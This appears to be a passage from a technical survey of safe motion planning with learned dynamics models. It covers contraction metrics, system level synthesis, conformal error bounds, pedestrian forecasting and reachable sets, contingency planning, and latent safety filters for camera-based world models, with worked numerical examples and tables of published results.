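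A *contraction metric* M(x) is a way of measuring distance that varies from state to state. Designers choose it together with a controller so that the measured distance between any two paths of the model shrinks at a rate of at least λ. Let r be the measured distance between the real and planned states, d the size of the model error, and m₁ and m₂ the smallest and largest factors by which M scales a squared distance. Then

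r′ ≤ −λr + √m₂ · d

This is the continuous-time counterpart of e_{k+1} ≤ L e_k + ε. The controller pulls the machine towards the plan at rate λ while the model error pushes it away.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, use this inequality with neural networks for both the model and the metric. They bound d by the distance to the nearest training data, as in the Lipschitz method. The bound therefore rises when the machine strays from its plan, which cancels part of the contraction. If the error bound rises by c per unit of distance, the remaining rate is

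λ − c√(m₂/m₁)

For a simulated rope that a robot drags by one end, the published values are λ = 0.0625, c = 0.023, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 3.36. The model error cancels two thirds of the contraction, leaving a rate of about 0.020. For a simulated drone, the formula has an extra factor for the controller's corrections, and the published values give a rate of about −0.06, so the bound on the drone's deviation keeps growing as the plan gets longer.

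The formula is valid only in a *trusted region*, the set of states and actions within a fixed radius of some training point. The planner grows a tree of candidate paths and calculates the tube along each new branch. It discards the branch if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted region. A small radius can break the region into pieces with no path between them, while a large one includes states where the model is less accurate and the tubes are wider.

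The earlier method by Knuth and colleagues needed as many independent actions as state variables, which ruled out cars and most drones. Chou and colleagues removed that requirement and compared their planner with four simpler ones. The table shows how often the simulated machine left its tube.

| Error bound and region | Car (50 trials) | Drone (65 trials) | Rope (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bound, inside the trusted region | 0 | 0 | 0 |
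| Average training error, inside the region | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside the region | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error, region ignored | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local bound, region ignored | 43 | 65 | 9 |

Using the largest training error as a uniform bound was too cautious for the drone, because it made the tube too wide to fit anywhere in the region. The same method was not cautious enough for the rope. The error between training points can be larger than at any of them, which probably explains the six failures with the rope. The good result in the first row needed both the local bound and the region.

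The planner depends on five constants estimated from samples, each with a 97.5% chance of being on the safe side. Multiplying these probabilities, as in the paper, gives an overall guarantee of about 88%. Planning took one to nine minutes per task on average, so this planner has to finish before the machine moves and cannot replan several times a second.

### Optimizing the path and the corrections together

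*System level synthesis* (SLS) chooses the path and the corrections in one calculation. Optimizing K directly is difficult because an error made now has an effect proportional to (A + BK)¹⁰ ten steps later, where A and B describe how the next state depends on the present state and the action. SLS avoids these powers by treating the effects of errors, rather than K, as the unknowns.

Let ξ_j be the unknown error in step j, scaled so that its size is at most 1, and let E_j convert it back to real units. SLS writes the real states and actions as

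x_k = z_k + Σ Φˣ_{k,j} ξ_j

u_k = v_k + Σ Φᵘ_{k,j} ξ_j

where both sums run over the steps j before k. Φˣ_{k,j} is the displacement that the error in step j still causes at step k, and Φᵘ_{k,j} is the correction made in response. They have to agree with the machine's motion:

Φˣ_{j+1,j} = E_j and Φˣ_{k+1,j} = A_k Φˣ_{k,j} + B_k Φᵘ_{k,j}

For a given path these equations are linear in the unknowns, which makes them much easier to solve than an equation with powers of K. A limit g that depends only on the state becomes

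g(z_k) + Σ ‖∇g(z_k) Φˣ_{k,j}‖ ≤ 0

The margin is the sum of only the machine's displacements toward the limit, so drift parallel to a wall does not add to it.

In the earlier example, A is 1.1, B is 1 and E is 5 cm. Without corrections, one error displaces the robot by 5 cm, then 5.5 cm, then 6.05 cm, and the errors of 15 steps add up to 1.6 m. If each correction is −0.3 times the displacement, the displacement from one error shrinks from 5 cm to 4 cm, then 3.2 cm, and the total is 0.24 m. SLS can vary this factor, correcting strongly just before a doorway and weakly in an open hall, where the robot has room to drift.

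### Conformal bounds inside the planner

In February 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues combined SLS with the weighted conformal bounds described earlier. For each state and action, a second neural network predicts an ellipsoid that describes the typical size and direction of the model's error. Conformal prediction then scales the ellipsoid to the chosen coverage, and the scaled ellipsoid replaces E_j. Because the planner accounts for how the ellipsoid changes along the path, it can search for paths on which the model is more accurate.

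In each cycle the planner does the following:

1. Shift the previous plan by one step and use it as a starting point.
2. Calculate the error ellipsoids and a linear approximation of the model along this path.
3. Improve the path and the corrections together, in a single pass.
4. Carry out the first action and add the observed model error to the calibration data.

The planner minimizes path cost, distance from the goal and tube size. An optional term favours paths near the training data. In a test of this term, a car's training data left out a circle in the middle of its route. With the term, the car took a longer path that mostly avoided the circle, and its average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.0034.

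The central theorem says that all T steps of one plan satisfy the limits with a probability of at least 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_T), where

σ_k = α_k + 2 Σ w_i d_i + γ_k

Here α_k is the permitted failure rate of the conformal bound at step k. The second term is the loss of coverage from calibration data that isn't exchangeable. In it, w_i is the normalized weight of calibration point i, and d_i is the total-variation distance between the error distributions at that point and at the planned point. The last term is needed because the planner calculates the ellipsoid at the planned state but needs it to hold for every state in the tube. This term grows with the length of the tube's longest axis, so a wider tube weakens the guarantee for the error bounds used to compute it.

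Srinivasan and colleagues limit the second term by assuming that d_i grows at most in proportion to distance. Suppose the error distribution shifts by 0.01 per unit of distance and the calibration points are 0.5 units away on average. The guarantee then drops by 2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one percentage point, per step. With α_k = 0.1/15, as in the experiments, the guarantee for a 15-step plan falls from 90% to 75% before γ_k is included.

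The main test used a simulated car with training data from two separate strips of ground. The start and goal were in different strips, so the car had to cross a 4 m gap between them, where its steering pulled it towards an obstacle and its speed changed unexpectedly. The drone had to fly around a sphere with a 0.8 m radius, surrounded by a 20 cm layer where the drone fell faster than its model predicted. Plain MPC used the same learned model without a margin. A third planner used a round error bound of fixed shape instead of the ellipsoid.

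| | Plain MPC | Round bound | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar conditions: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Car, familiar conditions: time per plan | 53 ms | 127 ms | 127 ms |
| Car, two strips: successful runs | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Car, two strips: time per plan | 54 ms | 131 ms | 130 ms |
| Drone: successful runs | 4 of 10 | no result | 8 of 10 |
| Drone: time per plan | 63 ms | no result | 222 ms |

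The differences are in the expected direction, but ten runs is a small sample. If the plain and full planners were equally reliable, a difference at least as large as the car's would occur by chance about half the time, and one at least as large as the drone's would occur about one time in six.

One of the full planner's two failures with the drone was a numerical breakdown without a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues write that the tube may need to widen faster to avoid collisions reliably. The drone's smallest distance from the spherical obstacle averaged 0.809 m, apparently measured from the obstacle's centre, so it typically passed within about a centimetre of the surface.

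The drone's model works in steps of 50 ms, but the full planner took 222 ms per plan on a laptop. At 5 m/s, a drone travels 1.1 m in 222 ms. The simulation could pause during planning, but a real drone would need faster software or a plan it can follow for several steps. A follow-up, *Pixels to Proofs* (June 2026), applies the same combination to learned codes for camera images.

### How long the guarantee lasts

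The 90% figure applies to a single plan that the machine carries out to the end. With replanning, the failure probabilities of all the first steps add up instead, as described earlier. The γ term drops out because the planner knows each plan's starting state.

| Plans carried out | Guaranteed probability, no coverage loss | With a loss of 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 75% |
| 50 | 67% | 17% |
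| 100 | 33% | none |
| 150 | none | none |

With the 1% loss, the guarantee is empty after 60 plans, or three seconds of flight at 50 ms per step.

Adding the probabilities is cautious, but it isn't the main reason for the decline. If each step failed independently with a probability of 1/150, the chance of completing 150 steps without a failure would be only 37%. But an error that exceeds its bound rarely causes a crash, because the tube allows for the worst errors within the bound at every step.

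A stricter α soon becomes impractical. A 99% guarantee over an hour at 20 plans a second would require about 7.2 million calibration errors and almost no coverage loss. The Gaussian-process guarantee that Koller and colleagues use doesn't weaken as the number of plans grows, but it depends on the assumed limit B.

The software also departs from the theory in several places. For example, it leaves out the theorem's margin for the error of the linear approximation, because that error was small in practice. If the tube allows a car's heading to be off by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, a car that drives 10 m can end up 20 cm short of the planned distance, while the linear approximation predicts no shortfall. At 0.1 radians the shortfall is 5 cm. The omitted error therefore roughly quadruples when the tube's width doubles, and the tube is widest in unfamiliar conditions.

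The planner has no terminal constraint either. The goal appears only in the cost function, so a plan can end in a state from which no safe plan exists, as happened to the warehouse robot. The theorem covers the plans the solver finds but doesn't guarantee that the solver will find the next one. It also assumes that the calibration errors are independent, whereas the errors the planner adds during a run depend on the states it has visited. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the effect is minor when the original calibration set is large.

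### The cost of large margins

A planner could avoid most violations by using a very wide tube, but then it may find no plan, as happened for the drone when the planner used the largest training error. If it does find a plan, the machine often has to move slowly, because it can usually follow slow movements more accurately.

In *Dynamic Tube MPC*, Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) measured this drawback with a model of a one-legged hopping robot that had to pass through a narrow gap. They first used a fixed tube wide enough for 90% of the tracking errors at speeds of up to 0.2 m/s. It didn't fit through the gap, so the robot couldn't reach its goal. Limiting the speed to 0.04 m/s everywhere made the tube narrow enough, but the trip took about 40 seconds.

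The team then trained a neural network to predict the width of the tube from the planned path and the robot's recent tracking errors. The planner could now make the tube narrower by slowing the robot down. The robot moved fast in the open and slowly in the gap, and the trip took about 20 seconds. The planner also guided the real robot between obstacles, replanning ten times a second.

The network learned from 409,600 random simulated paths of 20 seconds each, whereas the planner chooses its paths partly because their predicted tubes are narrow. Compton and colleagues shaped the random paths to resemble planned ones, and they call the remaining difference the method's main limitation. Even on paths like those in training, the tube should contain the robot only about 90% of the time. At ten steps a second, the robot would be outside the tube for about one step every second on average.

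## Predicting other road users and people

A tube leaves room for errors in the machine's own path. If the obstacle is a person, the planner also has to predict where that person will be, and this prediction is usually less accurate than the prediction of the machine's path.

A pedestrian's path depends on where they want to go, which no sensor measures, so several paths are often plausible. Someone walking towards a lamp post will pass it on the left or right, but a model that averages the two paths predicts that they will walk into it. People also react to the machine, so a pedestrian may wait for a fast car but walk out in front of a slow one.

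Many learned forecasters estimate how probable different paths are. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents one for traffic. Its inputs include safe distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which assume limits on how hard drivers brake. A planner can use such a forecast in several ways, or plan without one.

### Avoiding everywhere a person could reach

Without a forecast, the planner can assume only that a person has a top speed v_max. After t seconds, they are then somewhere in the *reachable set*

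‖y(t) − y(0)‖ ≤ v_max t

where y is the person's position. This is a disc that grows with time. At every moment, the machine must either stay outside the disc or still be able to stop before entering it. The guarantee needs no data about behaviour, and it holds however the person reacts to the machine, provided that the top speed and the measured position are right.

Suppose a car 5 m long is travelling at 10 m/s. A pedestrian is walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s and is 5 m from the strip the car will sweep over. The front of the car is 20 m from the pedestrian's line of travel, so the whole car will be past that line in 2.5 s. The car can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop.

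The decision depends on which of the maximum speeds in the IEEE 2846 survey the planner assumes. At 4.6 m/s, the pedestrian could cover 11.5 m in 2.5 s, so the car can't count on getting past first. It can continue for one second, until it is 10 m from the line. Then it has to brake, even if the pedestrian has stopped 3.6 m from its path, because the car would need another 1.5 s to get past and the pedestrian could cover 6.9 m in that time.

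At 1.8 m/s, the pedestrian could cover only 4.5 m in 2.5 s, and the car may drive on.

### Limiting the probability of a collision

The planner can instead accept any path whose predicted risk is low enough:

P(collision at any step of the plan) ≤ P_max

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used a limit of 1% for a small drone flying near a walking person. With the same limit, the car usually makes a different decision about the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is forecast to keep walking at 1.4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.6 m after 2.5 s. They should then still be 1.5 m, or 2.5 standard deviations, short of the car's path.

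| Prediction | Result for the next 2.5 s | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set, top speed 4.6 m/s | could cover 11.5 m of the 5 m | brake after 1 s at the latest |
| Reachable set, top speed 1.8 m/s | could cover 4.5 m of the 5 m | drive on |
| Forecast, standard deviation 0.6 m | 0.6% risk | drive on |
| Forecast, standard deviation 0.7 m | 1.6% risk | slow down |
| First forecast, plus a 3% chance of running at 3 m/s | 3.6% risk | slow down |

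The last row shows why a forecast has to include unlikely futures. A runner would be in front of the car just as it arrived, and a 3% chance of that contributes five times as much risk as all the uncertainty about the walker.

A limit of 1% is also far too high for a car. If each encounter carried a 1% risk, a car that passes 100 pedestrians a day would hit one a day on average. A limit of one in a million requires 4.8 standard deviations, or 2.9 m, so the planner would slow down for this pedestrian too.

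Calculating the exact risk of a whole plan takes too long, because a person's positions at successive moments depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any single moment, which can only underestimate the total. If the risk is 1% at each of ten moments, their method gives 1%, while the total could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. They acknowledge that this is optimistic but argue that constant replanning makes up for it. Replanning helps only if the machine can still get out of the way, but their drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 m/s in each direction, while people walked at about 1 m/s.

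The method treats the drone's own motion more strictly, planning with a tube of fixed size from a reachability calculation done in advance. The combined guarantee is therefore a worst-case bound for the drone and a probability for the human.

### Trusting a forecast less when it stops fitting

A forecast can be good for most people and wrong for the one in front of the robot, perhaps because they are avoiding a puddle that the robot hasn't detected. Fisac and colleagues have the robot check how well recent steps fit its model of the person. The model gives each possible step u from position x the probability

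P(u | x, β) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u))

where Q is minus the length of the person's route to their goal if they begin with that step. With a large β, the model predicts the shortest route almost with certainty. With β = 0, every step is equally probable. After each observed step, the robot updates its weight for each value of β:

new weight of β ∝ old weight of β × P(observed step | x, β)

Suppose a person is 5 m from their goal and can step 1 m straight ahead or at 45° to either side. A sidestep makes the route 0.35 m longer. Each sidestep has a probability of 2.8% with β = 10 and 33% with β = 0.05. If the robot gives the two values equal weight at first and the person sidesteps, the weight of β = 10 falls from 50% to 8%. The predicted probability of each sidestep on the next move rises from 18% to about 31%, so the region the robot avoids becomes wider. About three steps straight towards the goal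 raise the weight of β = 10 above 50% again.

The full method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations. The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. For comparison, they ran planners with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10.

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, the three planners performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive planner generally kept further away from them than either fixed planner and also reached its own goal sooner.
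- When people walked to a goal the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster.

The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot. A replayed recording can't react, so the experiment couldn't test this assumption. The robot also needs to see some unexpected steps before it becomes more cautious, and it may see only one if a pedestrian suddenly turns into the road.

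### Conformal regions around the forecast

The probabilities in a forecast may themselves be wrong. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use only the predicted positions and calibrate the region around them on recorded errors. For every predicted step τ, the planner requires

‖p_τ − ŷ_τ‖ ≥ d + C_τ

where p_τ is the machine's planned position, ŷ_τ the person's predicted position, d the required distance and C_τ the conformal bound on the forecast error. For a trip of T steps with a permitted failure rate of δ, each bound has a failure rate of δ/T, so the guarantee covers the whole trip despite the replanning.

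The guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a plan, that the calibration paths come from the same distribution as the new ones, and that the machine's actions don't change that distribution. Lindemann and colleagues consider the last assumption approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

In a simulation with three pedestrians and δ = 5%, the regions contained the complete paths in 498 of 500 tests. A planner that recalculated its path at every step had an average objective value of 367 (lower is better), compared with 414 for one that fixed its path at the start, because regions for the near future are smaller.

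In the second test, a simulated car drove through an intersection with four pedestrians. It came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, and five were permitted. Each run lasted 60 steps, but the team had calibrated the regions for 30 because data was limited. They also used the smallest region found for each look-ahead time, and softened the planner's limits because its model of the car differed from the simulator's. The result is encouraging, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

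Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, drop the assumption about the distribution. Their planner needs no earlier recordings. It adjusts the permitted failure rate after every observed error, as in the adaptive method described earlier. If the planner always finds a plan, the probability of keeping the required distance, averaged over T steps, is at least

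1 − δ − (δ_0 + η)/(Tη)

where δ_0 is the initial failure rate and η the speed of adjustment. With δ_0 = 0.05 and η = 0.005, the last term is 11/T, so it takes 1,100 steps to fall to one percentage point. With η = 0.05, it takes 200. But faster adjustment makes the regions change size suddenly, and the planner may then find no plan.

An average also permits failures at the worst moments. At 20 steps per second and δ = 2.5%, the planner may break the distance limit about once every two seconds.

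For each setting, the team ran 1,000 simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee. With δ = 2.5%, the planner kept finding plans in 83.8% of the simulations and avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. A planner that assumed normally distributed errors kept finding plans in 97.1% and avoided the frisbee in all of those, but it typically stayed almost twice as far from the frisbee. Wei (2024), in *Data-Driven Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments*, later tested a related method on real ground and aerial vehicles.

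After a series of misses, the adaptive rule can make the region infinitely large. Dixit and colleagues cap its size at the largest error physically possible, given how fast the obstacle can accelerate. At its most cautious, their planner therefore avoids roughly the obstacle's whole reachable set.

### The freezing robot

Very large regions can leave a robot with no acceptable path. Lindemann and colleagues, citing Trautman and Krause (2010), call this the *robot freezing problem*, in which too much uncertainty about people deadlocks the robot. The problem is worse over long horizons because the regions grow with each predicted step.

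The car from the earlier example shows how easily this happens with reachable sets. At a constant speed of v m/s, it needs v²/10 metres to stop and another 5 m to get its whole length past a person. It therefore takes v/10 + 5/v seconds to go from its last chance to brake to being fully past. The shortest this can be is 1.41 s, at about 7 m/s. Someone who can run at 4.6 m/s covers 6.5 m in that time, so at any constant speed the car could never pass anyone standing closer than 6.5 m to its path, which includes people on most pavements.

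A more realistic limit on movement helps a lot. If people standing still can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², they can cover only 2 m in 1.41 s. The guarantee then also depends on people staying within that limit.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured freezing in simulated crowds, with ten trials per setting. A planner with adaptive conformal regions, based on the method of Dixit and colleagues, never reached its goal in time when eight people were walking towards it. It took 102 s on average, compared with 39 s for the paper's new method, which succeeded in 90% of trials. A planner that ignored forecasts and only replanned around people's current positions collided in every trial of that setting.

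Their method separates proposing a path from checking it:

1. The planner treats the conformal regions as penalties, so it can always propose a path.
2. A separate check tests whether the whole path stays outside the regions.
3. If it doesn't, the software tests a set of prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down, holding still or braking in a turn, and chooses among those that pass.
4. If none passes, the robot brakes, and the software records that it had no certified action.

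A different rule for adjusting the regions also kept them from repeatedly becoming infinite. In an eight-person crowd moving in all directions, the success rate rose from 20% with the older planner to 100%. Collisions occurred in 20% of trials, compared with 10% for the older planner, a difference of one trial. Some of the apparent safety of a freezing robot comes from hardly moving.

The theory limits the average number of distance violations to δ plus three further terms. Two of them count the steps at which the robot had no certified action or had lost track of someone, so the limit is weak in a crowd where either is common. The third shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With the method's tuning constant set to 1, this third term is still about 20 percentage points after 3,000 steps and 11 after a million. A smaller constant tightens the limit but makes the regions jump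 to infinite size sooner.

### Keeping several futures open

A robot can also avoid freezing by not committing to one prediction too early. In *contingency planning*, the planner prepares a separate plan for each plausible future but requires all of them to begin with the same action. For futures m = 1, …, M with probabilities p_m, it solves

minimize Σ p_m × (cost of plan m)

subject to

- plan m satisfies every limit if future m occurs,
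- all plans have the same first action.

If it takes several steps to find out which future is occurring, the plans for each future must share all of those steps and can then differ. The planner needs only a shared beginning from which a safe continuation exists in each future, rather than one long path that is safe in all of them.

Suppose the pedestrian in the example will either stop at the kerb or walk across, and the car will be able to tell which in 1.2 s. If it holds its speed until then, it will be 8 m from the crossing line and need 10 m to stop. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² instead, it will be 8.7 m from the line, moving at 8.8 m/s, and need 7.7 m to stop. It can then stop if the pedestrian crosses and speed up if they don't. A planner that had to prepare a single path for both outcomes would brake to a stop.

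This works only if one of the listed futures occurs and the car recognizes it in time. If the pedestrian hesitates and the car doesn't recognize this for 1.5 s, gentle braking will have left the car 6.1 m from the line at 8.5 m/s, a speed from which it needs 7.2 m to stop. The planner should therefore assume that recognition will come late, or keep braking until it recognizes which future is occurring.

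### When the plan changes what people do

All the regions based on recorded errors can also become outdated when the vehicle drives differently, because people react to how it drives. Suppose engineers calibrate a forecast on cars that slow down well before a crossing. The errors are small, so the engineers reduce the margin, and the planner now drives faster and closer to pedestrians. Pedestrians who used to walk across start to wait, hurry or turn back, and the old errors no longer show how accurate the forecast is. Recalibrating changes the driving again, so the new errors may be out of date too.

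Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Their solution is to enlarge the margin by the greatest effect that the change of plan could have. Let r be the current margin, q the bound calculated from errors under the current plan, and κ a limit on how far people's paths can shift for each metre by which the margin changes. The new margin r′ must satisfy

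r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the new margin is 1.2 m. This is 0.8 m less than the old margin, and the reduction can increase the errors by up to 0.4 m. Adding that 0.4 m to q gives 1.2 m, which equals the new margin. After collecting new data, the engineers can reduce the margin again.

The team tested this in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car but the forecast leaves out this reaction. The target coverage was 90%. With ordinary recalibration after each change of plan, coverage fell almost to zero at first, and with a calibration that was never updated, it stayed near zero. The new method kept coverage at the target while the margin shrank and settled at about 0.78 m. Because the pedestrian moves away from the car, many of the errors outside the region were probably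 in a harmless direction.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. None of the methods caused a collision, including those that ignored the other drones' reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so a change in one drone's plan had little effect on them.

The guarantee depends on κ, a limit that assumes small changes in driving cause small changes in behaviour. But pedestrians often make yes-or-no decisions. If a car approaches slightly faster, someone may wait instead of crossing, which changes their position two seconds later by almost 3 m, more than any modest κ allows. The method also needs a safe starting margin and many encounters under each plan before the next change. The car simulation used 1,000 encounters per plan and the drone simulation used 200.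 The proof that the margin settles requires κ below 1/3, though the margin also settled in the drone test, which used 0.6.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that simulates how people might react to a robot's plan before the robot moves. The robot first plans with no margin. A simulator then generates many possible crowd responses to that plan, the software calculates conformal regions from the forecast errors in those simulations, and the robot plans again using the new regions. The simulation, calculation and replanning are repeated a fixed number of times or until the plan stops changing.

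Among ten people, the new method's regions contained a person's whole predicted path in 93% of cases, compared with 85% for regions calibrated on simulated crowds that contained no robot. This did not reduce failures. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 trials with the new method and in 99 with the old one.

The formal guarantee holds only if the repetition has converged. The probability of avoiding everyone over one plan is then at least 1 − αNT, for N people, T steps and a failure rate of α per person and step. The experiment used α = 0.05, N = 10 and T = 5, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 and therefore no guarantee. With the same N and T, a 90% guarantee would require α = 0.002.

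The robot's simulator used the same model of human behaviour as the simulated crowd in the test. Huang and colleagues think this is why one repetition was enough, and they expect to need more with real people. If the simulator predicts people's responses incorrectly, more repetitions will make the plan consistent with those incorrect predictions.

Adaptive methods avoid this dependence because they measure the errors that real reactions cause, but only after the reactions have occurred. Guo and colleagues ran their method on a four-legged robot that tracked pedestrians with a camera and a laser scanner, though their figures for success and collisions come from simulation. Their calibration covers errors in the forecast but does not account for errors in the tracked positions. If the camera places a pedestrian half a metre too far away, the region will be half a metre too far away as well.

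## Planning from camera images with learned world models

Most of the planners described so far start from a list of positions and speeds that other software estimates from sensor data. For some tasks, such a list is impractical. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, would need the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag. For such tasks, researchers train a *world model*, which learns its own description of the scene from camera images and predicts how the robot's actions change it.

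### From images to codes

The *encoder* E turns an image o into a compact code z = E(o). The learned dynamics f predict the next code from the current code and an action, z′ = f(z, a). A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while its code may have only 12.

A user gives the robot a task by supplying an image of the desired result. The planner then runs the usual loop, but it predicts codes instead of positions and speeds. It chooses the sequence of actions whose last predicted code is closest to the code of the goal image.

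Training requires only recordings of images and actions. In a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, the model learns to predict the code of the next image rather than the image itself. If this were the only training objective, the encoder could give every image the same code, which would make every prediction correct but useless. One way to prevent this is to reward codes that spread out like a normal distribution.

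Nobody knows what each of the 12 numbers means, so engineers can't write a safety limit for them as a formula. They usually train a classifier ℓ(z) instead, which should be positive for safe codes and negative for unsafe ones. The planner can then go wrong in three ways:

- *Encoder error:* the code leaves out something that matters for safety.
- *Dynamics error:* f predicts the wrong code.
- *Classifier error:* ℓ rates an unsafe code as safe.

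The error bounds described earlier address only the dynamics error.

### What the encoder leaves out

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested how encoder error affects a safety filter on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, the filter failed 85% of the time, because colour images reveal little about temperature.

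In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

Better dynamics can't correct such errors. Suppose the code contains only the pan's position. While the pan rests on the hotplate, the model predicts that the code will stay the same, and it does. The model error is zero while the wax overheats. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that, in a system of this kind, no check that uses only the codes and actions can detect the danger. They also show when a guarantee is still possible. If a barrier function on the codes satisfies its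 condition and nowhere overstates the safety of a chosen reference state for each code, the true safety value h satisfies

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

Here γ bounds the dynamics error, L is the steepest slope of the barrier function and α is the constant in the barrier condition. D is the most that h can fall below its value at the reference state, across all real states with the same code. If pans that look the same can be up to 15 °C hotter than their reference, D is 15 °C however accurate the dynamics are. The designer has to add both margins to the barrier, and if D has no upper limit, no barrier on these codes can guarantee safety.

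Engineers can reduce D only by changing what the encoder keeps. Kim and colleagues also trained a model on both kinds of image but ran it with the colour camera alone. This improved safety but made the robot more cautious.

### Latent safety filters

A *latent safety filter* applies reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a robot can still avoid failure, to the codes of a world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to specify, such as spilling sweets.

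The team labelled each recorded image as a failure or not and trained the classifier ℓ on the codes. This classifier recognizes a failure only once it is visible. To detect danger earlier, the filter uses a value function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of the average of V(z′) }

A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one simulated recording, the arm pushed two blocks, and they fell over. The classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks were lying down, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

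A code can have hundreds of numbers, which is too many to compute V on a grid, so a neural network learns V by trial and error inside the world model. The same training produces a fallback policy. During operation, the filter predicts the next code and allows the proposed action if V at that code is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy.

The equation resembles the earlier reachability equation, but it averages over the model's predictions instead of using the worst-case disturbance, so it leaves no margin for dynamics error. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all be wrong.

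The image-based filter still prevented many failures. It kept a simulated car with known motion safe when the car started from 240 of 250 states, compared with 246 for a filter given the exact state. In a simulated task of picking up a block between two others, a block toppled in 20% of runs with the filter and 36% without it. On a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles, a deliberately unsafe policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of only one sweet each.

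The team trained this filter on 1,300 recordings of red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags suitably but the learned dynamics didn't match how they moved.

*AnySafe* (2025) avoids training a new value function for each new kind of failure by training one filter for many possible constraints. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter treats codes sufficiently similar to the image's code as failures.

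### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also predict a safe outcome because its training data contains no example of the dangerous one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained without recordings of a car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the planned actions led into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

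Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that all predict the next code. It measures their disagreement u and replaces the classifier's output with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. A prediction now counts as a failure if the classifier rates it as unsafe or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Because the value function learns from this combined measure, the fallback policy also steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

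Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on familiar recordings. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, because the calibration data contains no unfamiliar situations.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the original filter, and 8% of attempts ran out of time, up from 1%.

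Ensembles can agree on a wrong prediction, as with the networks that had seen only dry roads. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that, in a slippery area, moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low there, and the earlier filters did not prevent the car from hitting an obstacle.

Their own filter compares each predicted code with the code of the actual next image. Adaptive conformal prediction turns recent prediction errors into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius of the next predicted code. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors and the radius grew, and the filter steered it away in time.

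The radius has an upper limit, because codes far from the prediction may not correspond to any real scene. Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps with an error larger than the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

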